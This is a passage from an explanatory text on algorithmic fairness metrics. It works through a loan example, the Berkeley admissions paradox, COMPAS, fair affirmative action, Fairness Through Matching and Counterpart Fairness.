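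Predictive parity counts only approved applicants, so the lender's own decisions determine who is compared. It can also lead to the opposite conclusion from statistical parity. Lender 1 has the same bar for both groups, but a reader might infer a lower bar for B from its borrowers' repayment rates (74% in A and 42% in B) and a higher one from its approval rates (74% in A and 26% in B).

### Admissions at Berkeley

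The best-known case of a misleading whole-group comparison is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for fall 1973. DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* reports that Berkeley admitted 44% of its 8,442 male applicants and 35% of its 4,321 female applicants overall, so statistical parity fails by 9 percentage points. The comparison looks quite different within six large majors, labeled A to F in the statistics textbook that DePaul draws on.

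| Major | All applicants | Women among them | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 933 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 585 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 918 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 792 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 584 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 714 | 341 | 6% | 7% |

Women had higher admission rates than men in four of the six majors and only slightly lower rates in the other two. Yet across all six, about 45% of the men and 30% of the women got in. This happened because about half of the men, but only 7% of the women, applied to majors A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

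A fairer summary gives men and women the same mix of majors. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* does this by weighting each major's admission rates by its total number of applicants, which gives a rate of 39% for men and 43% for women. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and J. W. O'Connell, who published the original analysis in *Science* in 1975, looked at the full set of departments and found that about as many seemed to favor women as men. Once they accounted for each department making its own decisions, they also found a small but statistically significant bias in favor of women.

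Everyone in the table has a counterpart, at least by major, since both men and women applied to all six. Whole-group averages can therefore mislead even when everyone has a counterpart, if the groups are distributed differently. Having counterparts makes the problem easier to fix. Only 25 women applied to major B, but that is enough to give a rate that can be reweighted. The loan example has no rate for high scorers in group B, and weighting can't supply one.

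The correction also depends on assuming that choice of major is a legitimate factor. That seems right for judging the admissions committees, who could only choose among their applicants. It would be less convincing if someone had steered women away from majors A and B.

### One threshold, different error rates

Error rates have a related problem. They can differ between groups even under a single standard, as they did at de Raaij's bank. Suppose a third lender approves every applicant with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and so accepts all high and middle scorers and refuses all low scorers.

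In A it approves all 100 applicants, including all 70 who would repay and all 30 who would not. In B it approves the 40 middle scorers, of whom 20 would repay. Its results are as follows:

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 100% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 29% |
| Share of borrowers who repay | 70% | 50% |
| Correct decisions | 70% | 70% |

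The lender fails statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, although the proportion of correct decisions happens to be the same in both groups. But it treats every middle scorer alike, and the riskiest borrower it will accept in either group has a 50% chance of repaying.

Economists call these least promising borrowers marginal, because they are the ones a slightly stricter lender would refuse. A lender that discriminated against B would demand a better chance of repayment from marginal borrowers in B than from those in A. Approval and error rates mostly reflect people further from the threshold, so they depend on how many such people each group contains. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this the problem of infra-marginality. At a fixed threshold, a group with a higher base rate tends to have a higher false positive rate. An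 auditor who finds a higher false positive rate in one group therefore can't tell from that alone whether the group faced a different threshold or had a different distribution of risk.

Corbett-Davies and Goel examine COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica reported that it produced more false positives among Black than white defendants in Broward County, Florida, and its developers replied that its predictive values were equal for both groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel used the same data to estimate the risk of violent reoffending. About 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offenses, so the groups' risk distributions had to differ, and any single threshold was likely to produce different error rates.

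They then deliberately made their predictions for Black defendants worse by merging low-risk and high-risk defendants into sets and giving everyone in a set its average risk. This left fewer Black defendants above the 25% detention threshold, and their false positive rate fell. It matched the rate for white defendants only when the scores were barely better than random. At that point, a defendant who would reoffend scored higher than one who would not 57% of the time, down from 76%. The Black defendants this system would detain are no longer the riskiest, and Corbett-Davies and Goel describe them as simply unlucky.

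A change in the denominator alone can also make the metric misleading. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start pursuing minor drug offenses that mostly involve Black people. Courts release the new defendants, who have a low risk of violence. Suppose judges originally detained 30 of 100 Black defendants who would not reoffend. If the new policy adds 50 more such defendants and judges release them all, the false positive rate falls from 30% to 20%, even though the policy has arguably harmed the Black community.

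In diabetes screening, the decision-maker has no obvious reason to favor either group. In a revised version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) used a national health survey of about 15,000 American adults to estimate each person's risk from age, body mass index and race. Diabetes affects about 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of White Americans. They found that if screening is recommended for anyone whose risk is at least 1.5%, 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans qualify. Among people without diabetes, 79% of Asian Americans and 67% of White Americans qualify. Statistical parity and equal false positive rates are therefore both violated by 12 percentage points, because more Asian Americans are at risk.

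They also prove that this is the normal case. When groups have different continuous distributions of risk, the screening policy that is best for the patients violates both of these metrics for "almost every" set of distributions. In its technical sense, "almost every" means roughly that exact equality is as unlikely as two randomly chosen decimals matching in every digit. The theorem doesn't establish how large the gap will be, and a regulator who tolerated small differences might often find nothing wrong.

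The argument depends on accurate risk estimates. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that rearrests only approximate reoffending, and that police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same low-level offenses, which is partly why they study violent crime. They also accept that past discrimination contributes to real differences in risk. Infra-marginality is therefore a possible innocent explanation for a gap in error rates, but someone still has to check whether it is the correct one.

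Applying one threshold to everybody doesn't prove equal treatment either. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that judges applicants only by zip code. In the loan example, suppose all of A live in one zip code and all of B in another. The bank correctly estimates a 70% chance of repayment in the first and 30% in the second. With a threshold of 50%, it approves all of A and none of B. Its estimates are accurate on average and it applies the same threshold to everyone, but it lends to A's 40 middle scorers and refuses B's 40, who are just as likely to repay. Comparing these counterparts is enough to reveal the discrimination.

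### Adjusting for who is in each group

Pfohl and colleagues studied how far an auditor can separate such explanations. They focused on disaggregated evaluation, the common practice of measuring a model's performance separately for each group and treating differences as signs of unfairness. They assumed that accurate prediction for every group serves the fairness goal, as it plausibly does in diabetes screening.

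They began by using causal graphs, diagrams of which variables influence which others, to describe several ways groups can differ. Under covariate shift, the groups have different characteristics, but people with the same characteristics have the same chance of the outcome. The loan example fits this pattern, as far as anyone can check, because half of the middle scorers repay in both groups. Under outcome shift, the characteristics have the same distribution in both groups, but people with the same characteristics have different chances of the outcome depending on their group. Other graphs covered label shift, combinations of these patterns, and data that do not represent the population.

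Pfohl and colleagues found that even the best predictions the available information allows do not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of the patterns they considered. More data or a better model would therefore not necessarily remove a gap, and removing it could require making some people's predictions worse.

They propose a controlled evaluation as a remedy. The auditor reweights the whole population to match one group's mix of characteristics, then compares performance in the reweighted population with performance in the group. Each person's weight is proportional to their propensity score, the probability that someone with their characteristics belongs to the group. If the performance difference disappears after reweighting, the group's mix of characteristics explains it.

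For group A in the loan example, high scorers get a weight of 1, middle scorers 0.5 and low scorers 0. The reweighted population is 60% high scorers and 40% middle scorers, the same as A. Lender 1 approves 74% of both, so the difference is zero. Lender 2 approves 49% of the reweighted population and 40% of A, a difference of −9 points. The method therefore gives the right result for both lenders, but Lender 2's matched gap shrinks from 45 points to 9. This happens because the high scorers appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out, and each middle scorer is compared with an average that includes A's own middle scorers.

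This weakness becomes serious as the overlap shrinks. If A and B had no overlap, every weight would be 0 or 1, the reweighted population would be A itself, and the difference would be zero however the lender behaved. Pfohl and colleagues note that when groups are nearly separable by their characteristics, controlling for those characteristics explains any difference in performance, whatever process produced the data. Finding no difference is then almost no evidence of fairness, so an auditor who uses this method also needs to report the amount of overlap.

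Simulations generally matched the theory. Pfohl and colleagues then used American Community Survey data, divided by race and ethnicity, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. For income, other characteristics explained much of the difference in model performance between groups, and adding race and ethnicity to the model improved predictions only a little. For insurance, other characteristics generally did not explain the differences, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. Similar performance gaps in a standard evaluation can therefore have different causes.

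A bad model can also pass the controlled evaluation. A lender that approved 10% of high scorers and 90% of low scorers would show a difference of zero, just like Lender 1, as long as it treated applicants with equal scores equally. And if the data misrepresent the population, for example because repayment records exist only for approved applicants, neither the standard evaluation nor the controlled one is reliable without assumptions about how people got into the data. Pfohl and colleagues recommend using controlled evaluations alongside standard ones and choosing the control variables based on knowledge of how the data arose.

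### What a whole-group gap measures

In these cases, the gap between groups is usually correct, and most of the trouble comes from what people infer from it. Lender 1 does give loans to 74% of A and 26% of B, whether or not the people in each group have comparable counterparts in the other. At Berkeley, women who applied were less likely than men to be admitted. These figures are misleading only as evidence that the lender or the admissions committees treated similar people differently.

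A defender of group metrics can therefore accept nearly everything above and still want everyone counted. If the question is who receives credit in a town, or whether a lending policy will widen an existing wealth gap, leaving out the 120 non-comparable applicants would give the wrong answer. An accurate model can still make disparities worse, and Pfohl and colleagues argue that fairness depends on how a policy affects people's outcomes and is not an inherent property of a model.

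This defense limits what statistical parity can show. If Lender 1's 48-point gap doesn't prove unequal treatment, then Lender 2's gap of zero doesn't prove equal treatment. Wang and colleagues' objection is strong against an auditor who clears Lender 2 because of its approval rates, but much weaker against one who only wants to know how many people in each group got a loan.

A whole-group metric can sometimes reveal discrimination that a comparison of matched people misses. Dwork and colleagues describe a population in which a protected group makes up 10%. Nine-tenths of its members have low credit scores, as do an equal number of people outside the group. In a population of 1,000, that is 90 of the group's 100 members and 90 of the 900 others. A vendor who wants to exclude the group could replace the ordinary advertisement for people with low scores with a blatantly hostile one, which would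 drive away 90% of the protected group and only 10% of everyone else. The whole-group gap is 80 percentage points, but the matched gap is zero because the vendor treats both groups identically within each credit band.

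## What happens to individuals when equal group outcomes are imposed?

The vendor with the hostile advertisement also obeys the Lipschitz condition, because people with low credit scores are far from people with high ones. Dwork and colleagues conclude that when two groups are far apart, individual fairness may not stop a vendor from getting rid of most of a protected group.

Statistical parity would stop this vendor, but adding it to the Lipschitz condition causes a different problem. Suppose the vendor has a better and a worse loan offer. Let p₁ be the chance that a person with a high score sees the better offer, and p₀ the chance for a person with a low score. Nine-tenths of the protected group have low scores and nine-tenths of everyone else have high ones, so parity requires

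0.9p₀ + 0.1p₁ = 0.1p₀ + 0.9p₁

This holds only if p₀ = p₁, so the vendor has to ignore credit scores. Dwork and colleagues accept that this policy is fair, since it treats everyone identically, but it doesn't account for the vendor's potential losses.

The loan example gives almost the same result. If the lender treats all middle scorers alike, they add equally to both groups' approval rates, so parity requires A's high scorers and B's low scorers to have the same chance of a loan. A lender could meet both standards by approving 90% of high scorers, 50% of middle scorers and 90% of low scorers. Under the same loss function, it loses 60 units, compared with 12 for Lender 1. Any other lender that met both standards would also lose 60.

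A middle scorer in B could reasonably complain that this lender prefers people with worse credit. *Matching Code and Law* (Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann, 2017) rules this out by adding a requirement called monotonicity, under which a person with a better original score must do at least as well as a person with a worse one. The paper notes that when groups differ, the only way to satisfy individual fairness, statistical parity and monotonicity together is to give everyone the same score. In the loan example, high and low scorers already have equal chances, so monotonicity requires middle scorers to have the same chance.

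Xu and Strohmer (2024) reach a similar result for predictions on a continuous scale in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*. They consider only the most accurate predictions that achieve parity, which excludes constant predictions and random noise that satisfy both standards but are useless. Under mild assumptions, these most accurate predictions violate the Lipschitz condition unless the original predictions already satisfied parity. To equalize the groups while losing as little accuracy as possible, the correction has to give people with identical original predictions different corrected predictions depending on their group, which the Lipschitz condition forbids.

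### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues respond by keeping statistical parity and relaxing the Lipschitz condition only for pairs of people from different groups, an approach they call fair affirmative action. They argue that preferential treatment inherently means treating the groups differently, and that distances between groups may be less reliable than distances within them.

The method begins by mapping each member of one group to a set of probabilities over the members of the other. In the loan example, let μx(y) be the probability that x, an applicant in B, maps to y, an applicant in A. The method chooses these probabilities to

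minimize the average over x in B of Σ μx(y) d(x, y)

subject to D(μx, μx′) ≤ d(x, x′) for every x and x′ in B

with the whole of B spread evenly over the whole of A, up to a tolerance ε

This is the earthmover problem with an extra rule that similar members of B must have similar partners. Next, a linear program like the original one finds the best treatment for A alone. Each member of B then receives the average treatment of their partners:

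Mx = Σ μx(y) My

Suppose the lender keeps treating A as Lender 1 does, approving 90% of high scorers and 50% of middle scorers. A middle scorer in B maps to a high scorer in A with probability 0.84 and to a middle scorer with probability 0.16. A low scorer in B maps to a high scorer with probability 0.44 and to a middle scorer with probability 0.56. Across all of B, the probability of mapping to a high scorer is (0.4 × 0.84) + (0.6 × 0.44) = 0.6, which matches the share of A with high scores. Middle and low scorers' probabilities of mapping to a high scorer differ by 0.4, the most that the distance between them allows.

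The approval rates in B follow directly:

middle: (0.84 × 90%) + (0.16 × 50%) = 83.6%

low: (0.44 × 90%) + (0.56 × 50%) = 67.6%

These average 74%, the same as in A. The table compares this lender with Lender 1 and two others that achieve parity while treating A the same way.

| | Lender 1 | Parity and the full Lipschitz condition | Parity, Lipschitz only within groups | Fair affirmative action |
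|---|---|---|---|---|
| High in A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Middle in A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Middle in B | 50% | 50% | 98% | 83.6% |
| Low in B | 10% | 90% | 58% | 67.6% |
| All of B | 26% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Lender's loss | 12 | 60 | 40.8 | 46.6 |

A lender that dropped the condition between groups would lose the least of the three lenders that achieve parity. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* describes fair affirmative action roughly as letting the lender treat similar people from different groups differently. Dwork and colleagues want somewhat more. Their method minimizes distances between partners, which in this example narrows the gap between middle scorers from different groups from 48 percentage points to 33.6.

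A's middle scorers have the strongest complaint. Their chance of a loan has not changed, but applicants in B with the same credit score now do much better, and so do B's low scorers. Their position would be worse if the lender had limited funds. The new policy raises the number of loans from Lender 1's 100 to 148, so a lender that could fund only 100 would have to cut approvals in A to fund the increase in B.

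### What the method guarantees

Dwork and colleagues prove in Proposition 4.1 that these policies achieve statistical parity up to the tolerance ε and still satisfy the Lipschitz condition for every pair of people in the same group. In B, for example, middle and low scorers end up 16 points apart, well within the 40 that the metric allows.

Proposition 4.2 limits how badly the method can violate the condition between groups. For each person in B, take the comparison with someone in A that exceeds the permitted difference by the most. On average, the excess is no larger than the average distance in the mapping:

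average over x in B of max over y in A [D(Mx, My) − d(x, y)] ≤ d_EM+L(B, A)

Here d_EM+L is the smallest average distance that the first step can achieve. The proof uses the fact that x's treatment is an average of the treatments of x's partners. Each partner is in A and so satisfies the Lipschitz condition with y. By the triangle inequality, the distance from a partner to y is at most the distance from x to y plus the distance from x to the partner.

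In the loan example, the limit is 0.48 and the actual average is zero, but neither figure is very reassuring. A middle scorer in B exceeds the permitted difference by 0.336 when compared with a middle scorer in A. A low scorer's closest comparison is 0.224 below the permitted difference, and there are enough low scorers to cancel out the excess in the average. All 1,600 pairs of middle scorers from different groups still violate the condition.

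Dwork and colleagues say that minimizing distances between groups also protects against the self-fulfilling prophecy. This protection looks fragile in the loan example. Every mapping there that uses A in the right proportions has the same average distance, including one that approves 80.4% of low scorers and only 64.4% of middle scorers. If a regulator set the distance between high and low scorers slightly below 0.8, minimizing distance would select this reversed policy. It matches more of B's middle scorers with their counterparts in A, at distance zero, and more of B's low scorers with A's high scorers to keep the proportions right. A regulator who wants better-qualified members of B to do better would have to require that separately.

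The full method also takes into account the lender's losses on B. In the linear program for A, it adds to each person's loss the losses from the members of B who map to that person. This can hurt A. In the loan example, the lender would lose the same 46.6 units by approving 40% of A's high scorers and none of its middle scorers, which would bring both groups down to a 24% approval rate. Dwork and colleagues note that a regulator can leave this step out, for example if the lender knows little about B or if past discrimination gives B a special legal status.

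"Fairness Through Awareness" also suggests changing the metric instead of relaxing the condition. One philosophy behind affirmative action holds that people without equal access to resources have potential that the usual measures miss. On that view, the strongest members of a disadvantaged group resemble the strongest members of the other group, even if their scores are lower. Suppose the regulator treats B's middle scorers as equivalent to A's high scorers, and B's low scorers as equivalent to A's middle scorers. The earthmover distance falls from 0.48 to 0.08, so a lender that satisfies the full Lipschitz condition can have a gap of at most 8 points between the groups. Adjusting the metric this way is a major decision, though, because the middle scorers in the two groups are no longer treated as counterparts.

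The name "fair affirmative action" has drawn criticism too. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) objected that American courts had rejected racial quotas and point systems in university admissions, and had allowed race only as one of many factors in assessing an individual. A method that guarantees equal rates looks a lot like a quota. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions has since made the law stricter for universities.

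Dwork and colleagues left open how to handle overlapping protected groups, as when a policy covers both sex and race. Zehlike and colleagues address this, and they also object to using the advantaged group as the standard for everyone else. They move all groups toward an intermediate distribution that is as close as possible to the original ones, and a setting determines how far each group moves. They warn that if a usually disadvantaged group scores unusually well, the method would take away part of its advantage.

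### Hidden pairs

Fair affirmative action deliberately pairs people from the two groups. Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025) show in *Fairness Through Matching* that a model can also pair them without anyone intending it. The model gives each person a score from 0 to 1, such as an applicant's chance of approval. The paper proves that whenever these scores have the same distribution in both groups, some transport map pairs the groups so that both people in each pair get the same score.

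When the groups are the same size, an auditor can easily find these pairs by sorting each group by score and matching people of the same rank. Everybody gets a partner, including people who have no comparable counterpart in the other group. Partners need only have the same score, and may have nothing else in common.

Kim and colleagues illustrate this with two groups whose members are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on some characteristic. One model accepts the top half of both groups. Another accepts the top half of one group and the bottom half of the other. Both accept 50% of each group, so they score the same on a group metric. But if each person is paired with someone in the other group who gets the same decision, the pairs can be identical under the first model and are half the scale apart under the second.

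The second kind of model can arise in practice. The blog post *approaching fairness* (2016) describes a luxury hotel chain that shows a promotion to the same share of white and Black people, but chooses wealthy white people, who might visit, and less affluent Black people, who probably won't. This can happen unintentionally, because an advertiser with little data on a minority may target the majority accurately but guess more or less at random within the minority.

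Kim and colleagues measure how differently a model treats the people in a given set of pairs. They call this measure Matched Demographic Parity. For a model f and a transport map T from A to B, it is

ΔMDP(f, T) = average over x in A of |f(x) − f(T(x))|

The absolute value stops good treatment in one pair from canceling out bad treatment in another. Despite its name, this measure differs from the matched gap because it includes everyone, however far apart the partners are.

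Two theorems connect the measure to ordinary group fairness. By Theorem 3.3, if the total variation distance between the two groups' score distributions is at most δ, there is a transport map for which ΔMDP is at most 2δ. This map pairs people from the two groups within score bands no wider than δ, so their scores differ by at most δ. At most a share δ of each group is left over, and pairing these people in any way adds at most δ to the average.

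Conversely, by Theorem 3.7, if ΔMDP is at most δ for some transport map, then the gap between the groups' average scores is at most δ, and so is the earthmover distance between their score distributions. This holds whichever map is used, even one that pairs the best applicants in A with the worst in B. Treating partners alike therefore guarantees group fairness, but it makes sense only if the partners are well chosen.

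Equal average approval rates are not enough for Theorem 3.3 to give a useful bound on ΔMDP. Lender 2 approves 40% of each group, but nobody in A has the same chance of approval as anybody in B, so the total variation distance between the distributions is 1, its maximum. The theorem's upper bound on ΔMDP is then 2, which holds for any model. Even with the most favorable pairs, partners' chances of approval differ by 16 percentage points on average. Those pairs match B's middle scorers with high scorers from A, and A's middle scorers with low scorers from B, so none of the 80 middle scorers is paired with a counterpart.

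### Choosing better pairs

If two models are about equally accurate and equally fair to groups, Kim and colleagues recommend the one with the lower transport cost. The transport cost is the average squared distance between partners, using the pairs that the model treats most alike. When it is low, the model achieves parity by giving similar scores to people who are reasonably similar.

A low transport cost does not guarantee equal treatment of counterparts. The lender that approves 90% of high scorers, 50% of middle scorers and 90% of low scorers pairs A's high scorers with B's low scorers and the middle scorers with each other, for a transport cost of 0.6 × 0.8² = 0.384. Another lender treats A the same way but gives a 90% chance to B's 40 middle scorers and 20 of its low scorers, and a 50% chance to the other 40 low scorers. Its transport cost is 0.256, because distances are squared and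 one long move therefore adds more than two moves of half the length. Unlike the first lender, the second respects the order of credit scores within B, but the matched gap rises from zero to 40 points.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people their method treats as similar may be dissimilar by the standard of individual fairness, especially when the groups are very different. Because group B contains no good match for a high scorer in group A, the method can only find the closest one available.

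Fairness Through Matching (FTM) is a training algorithm based on this idea. It first chooses a transport map, then trains a model to be as accurate as possible while keeping ΔMDP small for that map. The main version pairs people to minimize the average squared distance between their characteristics. It matches small, equally sized random batches from each group because matching everyone at once would be slow.

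They expected these models to be fairer to subsets, such as people over 60, that nobody had told the algorithm to protect. This is reasonable because nearby partners are more likely to belong to the same subset. A third theorem supports it by limiting the gap between groups within a subset to the sum of three terms. One grows with the square root of the transport cost, another grows with δ, and the third is the total variation distance between the two groups' members within the subset, which no algorithm can reduce. Among loan applicants with at least a middle score, 60% of those in A are high scorers and none of those in B are, so the third term alone is 0.6. The theorem's guarantee is therefore weak for subsets that include many non-comparable people.

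### The experiments

Kim and colleagues tested FTM on four standard datasets: Adult (whether people earn more than $50,000), German (credit ratings), Dutch (high-level occupations), and Bank (whether customers open a term deposit). The protected groups were men and women, except in Bank, where they were age groups. They compared FTM with three other methods. Reduction trains a classifier under a parity constraint, Reg penalizes the gap in average scores between groups, and Adv trains a second network to predict a person's group from the model's output and penalizes the model when that prediction is correct.

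At matched levels of overall parity, the methods differed within subsets. These are the gaps between men and women in the share of favorable predictions, in percentage points:

| Subset | Reduction | Reg | Adv | FTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, older people | 7.3 | 7.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| German, younger people | 11.8 | 11.6 | 12.2 | 7.7 |
| Dutch, married | 25.8 | 37.2 | 23.7 | 20.4 |
| Dutch, not married | 6.1 | 13.1 | 9.5 | 6.8 |

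FTM had the smallest gap in three of the four subsets. The Dutch results are more convincing, at least against Reduction and Reg, because their standard errors are well under one point. Each German test set had only 200 people, and the standard errors are between one and five points, large enough to account for much of the difference between methods. The smallest gap for married people in the Dutch data was still 20 points, so choosing better pairs reduced the problem but did not remove it. Kim and colleagues also drew 1,000 random subsets from each of the four datasets, and FTM produced the fewest extreme gaps in every dataset.

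One test of individual fairness is to change only a person's group label and check whether the prediction stays the same. FTM's predictions stayed the same for 93.5% of people in Adult, 96.5% in German and 98.0% in Dutch, the best result on each. On Bank, Reg did better, with 97.8% to FTM's 97.2%. FTM gave up almost no accuracy, staying within 0.1 percentage points of the best rival on every dataset.

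This is a narrow test of individual fairness. The bank that judged applicants only by zip code would score 100%, because it never used the group label. The test is also hard to interpret for non-comparable people, because changing a high scorer's label from A to B creates an applicant unlike anyone in the data, and the model has to extrapolate to make a prediction.

Kim and colleagues also looked for signs of the self-fulfilling prophecy. They made the strong assumption that a model trained without any fairness constraint was correct about who was qualified. They then counted unqualified people in the advantaged group who gained a favorable prediction, and qualified people in the disadvantaged group who lost one. On Adult, FTM made 11 such changes, compared with 35 for Reduction, 77 for Adv and 106 for Reg. On Bank, FTM made 13, and the other methods made between 61 and 76. On Dutch, Reduction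 did slightly better, with 8 changes to FTM's 10.

A second version of FTM also tries to pair people who have the same actual outcome, such as two people who both earn more than $50,000. On Adult, at one level of parity, this raised accuracy from 82.6% to 83.0% and cut the gap in true positive rates from 3.1 to 2.1 points. But the people it paired were less alike in other characteristics, so Kim and colleagues generally recommend the original version.

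The same counts show whose predictions changed to reach parity, which the fairness scores don't measure. On Adult, the unconstrained model gave favorable predictions to 2,330 people in the advantaged group. FTM took them away from 1,364 (59%) and gave new ones to only 29 people in the disadvantaged group. Reduction reached the same gap in average scores while taking away 629 and giving 262. FTM therefore narrowed the gap almost entirely by making the advantaged group worse off. That may not matter much when a model only predicts incomes, but if the predictions decided loans, more than a thousand people would have lost one and hardly anyone in the disadvantaged group would have gained one.

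## Can fairness be measured only among comparable people?

Fairness Through Matching gives everyone a partner, even when the match is poor. Counterpart Fairness, by Wang and colleagues, instead leaves people without a suitable match out of the comparison. It finds pairs of similar people from different groups and measures how differently a model treats the two people in each pair. People without a counterpart can still help train the model, but they don't affect its fairness score.

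### Finding the pairs

The method needs a distance d between people and a threshold δ. A member x of the smaller group is comparable if the other group contains someone, x′, with

d(x, x′) ≤ δ

Wang and colleagues call x and x′ δ-counterparts. Some people have several, so the method picks one for each comparable member of the smaller group. If this produces N pairs and the model f gives each person a score, then

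matched gap = | (1/N) Σ [f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ′)] |

In the loan example, a threshold of zero selects only the 80 middle scorers, so Lender 1's matched gap is zero. At a threshold of 0.4, B's low scorers also count as counterparts of A's middle scorers. If we then match each of B's 100 members to the nearest person in A, allowing several to share the same partner, Lender 1's matched gap rises to 24 points, although its decisions are the same.

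Real records rarely come with an agreed distance, so Wang and colleagues find counterparts in two steps. The first matches people on the propensity score, which Pfohl and colleagues used as a weight:

e(x) = P(G = B | X = x)

Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin introduced the propensity score in 1983 to compare treated and untreated people in studies without random assignment. In a fairness study, group membership takes the place of the treatment, so two people with similar scores are about equally likely to belong to the group, given their characteristics.

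Two people can have the same propensity score and little else in common. An old patient with a mild illness and a young one with a severe illness might be equally likely to be Black. The second step therefore compares the characteristics themselves, using a Mahalanobis distance. In its standard form this is

d(x, y) = √[(x − y)ᵀ W (x − y)]

The matrix W sets how much each characteristic counts and allows for characteristics that rise and fall together, such as two blood pressure readings. Wang and colleagues start with the inverse of a covariance matrix computed from the people who passed the first step, then adjust W in small steps to reduce a cost function.

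They checked the result on intensive-care records, where Black and White patients differed significantly on 10 of 16 characteristics. Matching on propensity scores alone left five significant differences, and both steps together left none. Part of this improvement comes from the smaller sample, because the same difference is less likely to reach significance among a few hundred people than among ten thousand. The sizes of the differences are better evidence, and they shrank for 14 of the 16 characteristics. The gap in average organ-failure scores, for example, fell from 8.2% of the mean to 2.7%.

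### An earlier use of matching

Fairness researchers had used matching before. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019) used it to ask whether women would have earned more if they had been men. They paired women in the Adult census data with similar men and treated each man's income as an estimate of what the matched woman would have earned as a man. *Under the Radar* (2021) applied a similar idea to Indian villages, pairing those with a large share of people from scheduled castes and tribes with those that had a smaller share.

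Khademi and colleagues tried five matching methods. Exact matching, which requires partners to agree on every characteristic, found no pairs. The other four used propensity scores, and two also set a caliper, a limit on how far apart partners' scores may be. In the Adult data, women's odds of earning more than $50,000 were between 0.52 and 0.56 times those of the men they were matched with. When the researchers instead reweighted the whole population, the ratio was 0.34, so matching made the apparent disadvantage smaller but did not remove it.

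Their other dataset covered New York police stops of Black-Hispanic and White men in 2014. When the whole population was reweighted, Black-Hispanic men had an estimated 1.31 times the odds of arrest, a statistically significant difference. Four matching methods gave estimates from 1.05 to 1.38, none of them significant. An auditor could therefore have reported bias or no significant evidence of it, depending on whether they used reweighting or matching. The matching estimates differed by up to 0.33, more than the 0.31 gap between the whole-population estimate and equal odds.

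### What the matched gap guarantees

Wang and colleagues connect their measure to individual fairness with a short theorem. Suppose a model satisfies the Lipschitz condition with the distance multiplied by a constant L, which is 1 in Dwork and colleagues' version. Then the matched gap is at most δL:

| average of f(x) − f(x′) | ≤ average of | f(x) − f(x′) | ≤ average of L d(x, x′) ≤ δL

With a threshold of 0.4, a lender that satisfies the original condition can have a matched gap of at most 40 points. Lender 1's gap of 24 points is within that limit.

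Wang and colleagues also point out that the gap vanishes as L approaches zero, but this is not very useful because a model with L = 0 makes the same prediction for everyone.

The converse of the theorem is false, because unfair treatment in one pair can cancel unfair treatment in another. Suppose a lender approves only the member from A in 20 of the 40 pairs of middle scorers and only the member from B in the other 20. The matched gap is zero, but all 40 pairs violate the Lipschitz condition. Matching also covers only the closest pairs, as *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) notes.

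The matched gap can, however, reveal a bias that the Lipschitz condition permits. Imagine that middle scorers in A and B are at distance 0.1 and that a lender always gives the ones in B a chance 5 points lower. No single pair breaks the condition, yet every pair favors A. Wang and colleagues look for this kind of consistency with a paired t-test, which divides the average difference within pairs by its standard error:

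t = average difference ÷ (s / √N)

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences. A small gap can produce a large t if nearly every pair differs in the same direction, and chance alone rarely produces a large t.

### Larger gaps among counterparts

Wang and colleagues applied the method to two real datasets. One contains intensive-care records for 990 Black and 9,254 White patients with sepsis, and the model predicts whether each patient will receive no ventilation, supplemental oxygen or invasive ventilation. The other contains COMPAS records for 5,153 Black and 3,579 White defendants, and the model predicts re-arrest. Both models were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

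The table gives average gaps between Black and White people over five rounds of testing, each on a different fifth of the data. The figures after ± show how much the matched gaps varied between rounds.

| Measure and dataset | Everyone | Counterparts only | People without a counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity, intensive care | 0.035 | 0.058 ± 0.038 | 0.048 |
| Statistical parity, COMPAS | 0.275 | 0.442 ± 0.106 | 0.218 |
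| Equalized odds, intensive care | 0.102 | 0.266 ± 0.204 | 0.104 |
| Equalized odds, COMPAS | 0.141 | 0.435 ± 0.119 | 0.191 |
| Predictive parity, intensive care | 0.158 | 0.477 ± 0.275 | 0.185 |
| Predictive parity, COMPAS | 0.086 | 0.366 ± 0.176 | 0.085 |

Every gap is larger among people with counterparts than in the whole population, with t-test p-values below 0.001. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models treat similar people differently by race, and that the much larger number of people without counterparts dilutes the evidence. Dilution alone would put the overall gap between the gap for people with counterparts and the gap for people without them. This is the case for statistical parity on COMPAS, but on the intensive-care data the overall gap is smaller than both.

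A test on simulated data is easier to interpret, because Wang and colleagues decided in advance who was comparable. They created 100 people in one group and 1,000 in the other who resembled nobody in the opposite group, then added 50 pairs of near-identical people. They trained one model on everyone and repeated the experiment 100 times. The overall gap averaged 0.445, and the matched gap averaged 0.038.

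They next tried to fix the overall gap by raising the smaller group's threshold for a positive prediction from 0.5 to 0.85. This cut the overall gap to 0.065, which an auditor who checked only statistical parity would have recorded as a great improvement. But the matched gap rose to 0.708, because nearly all the matched members of the smaller group who had positive predictions lost them.

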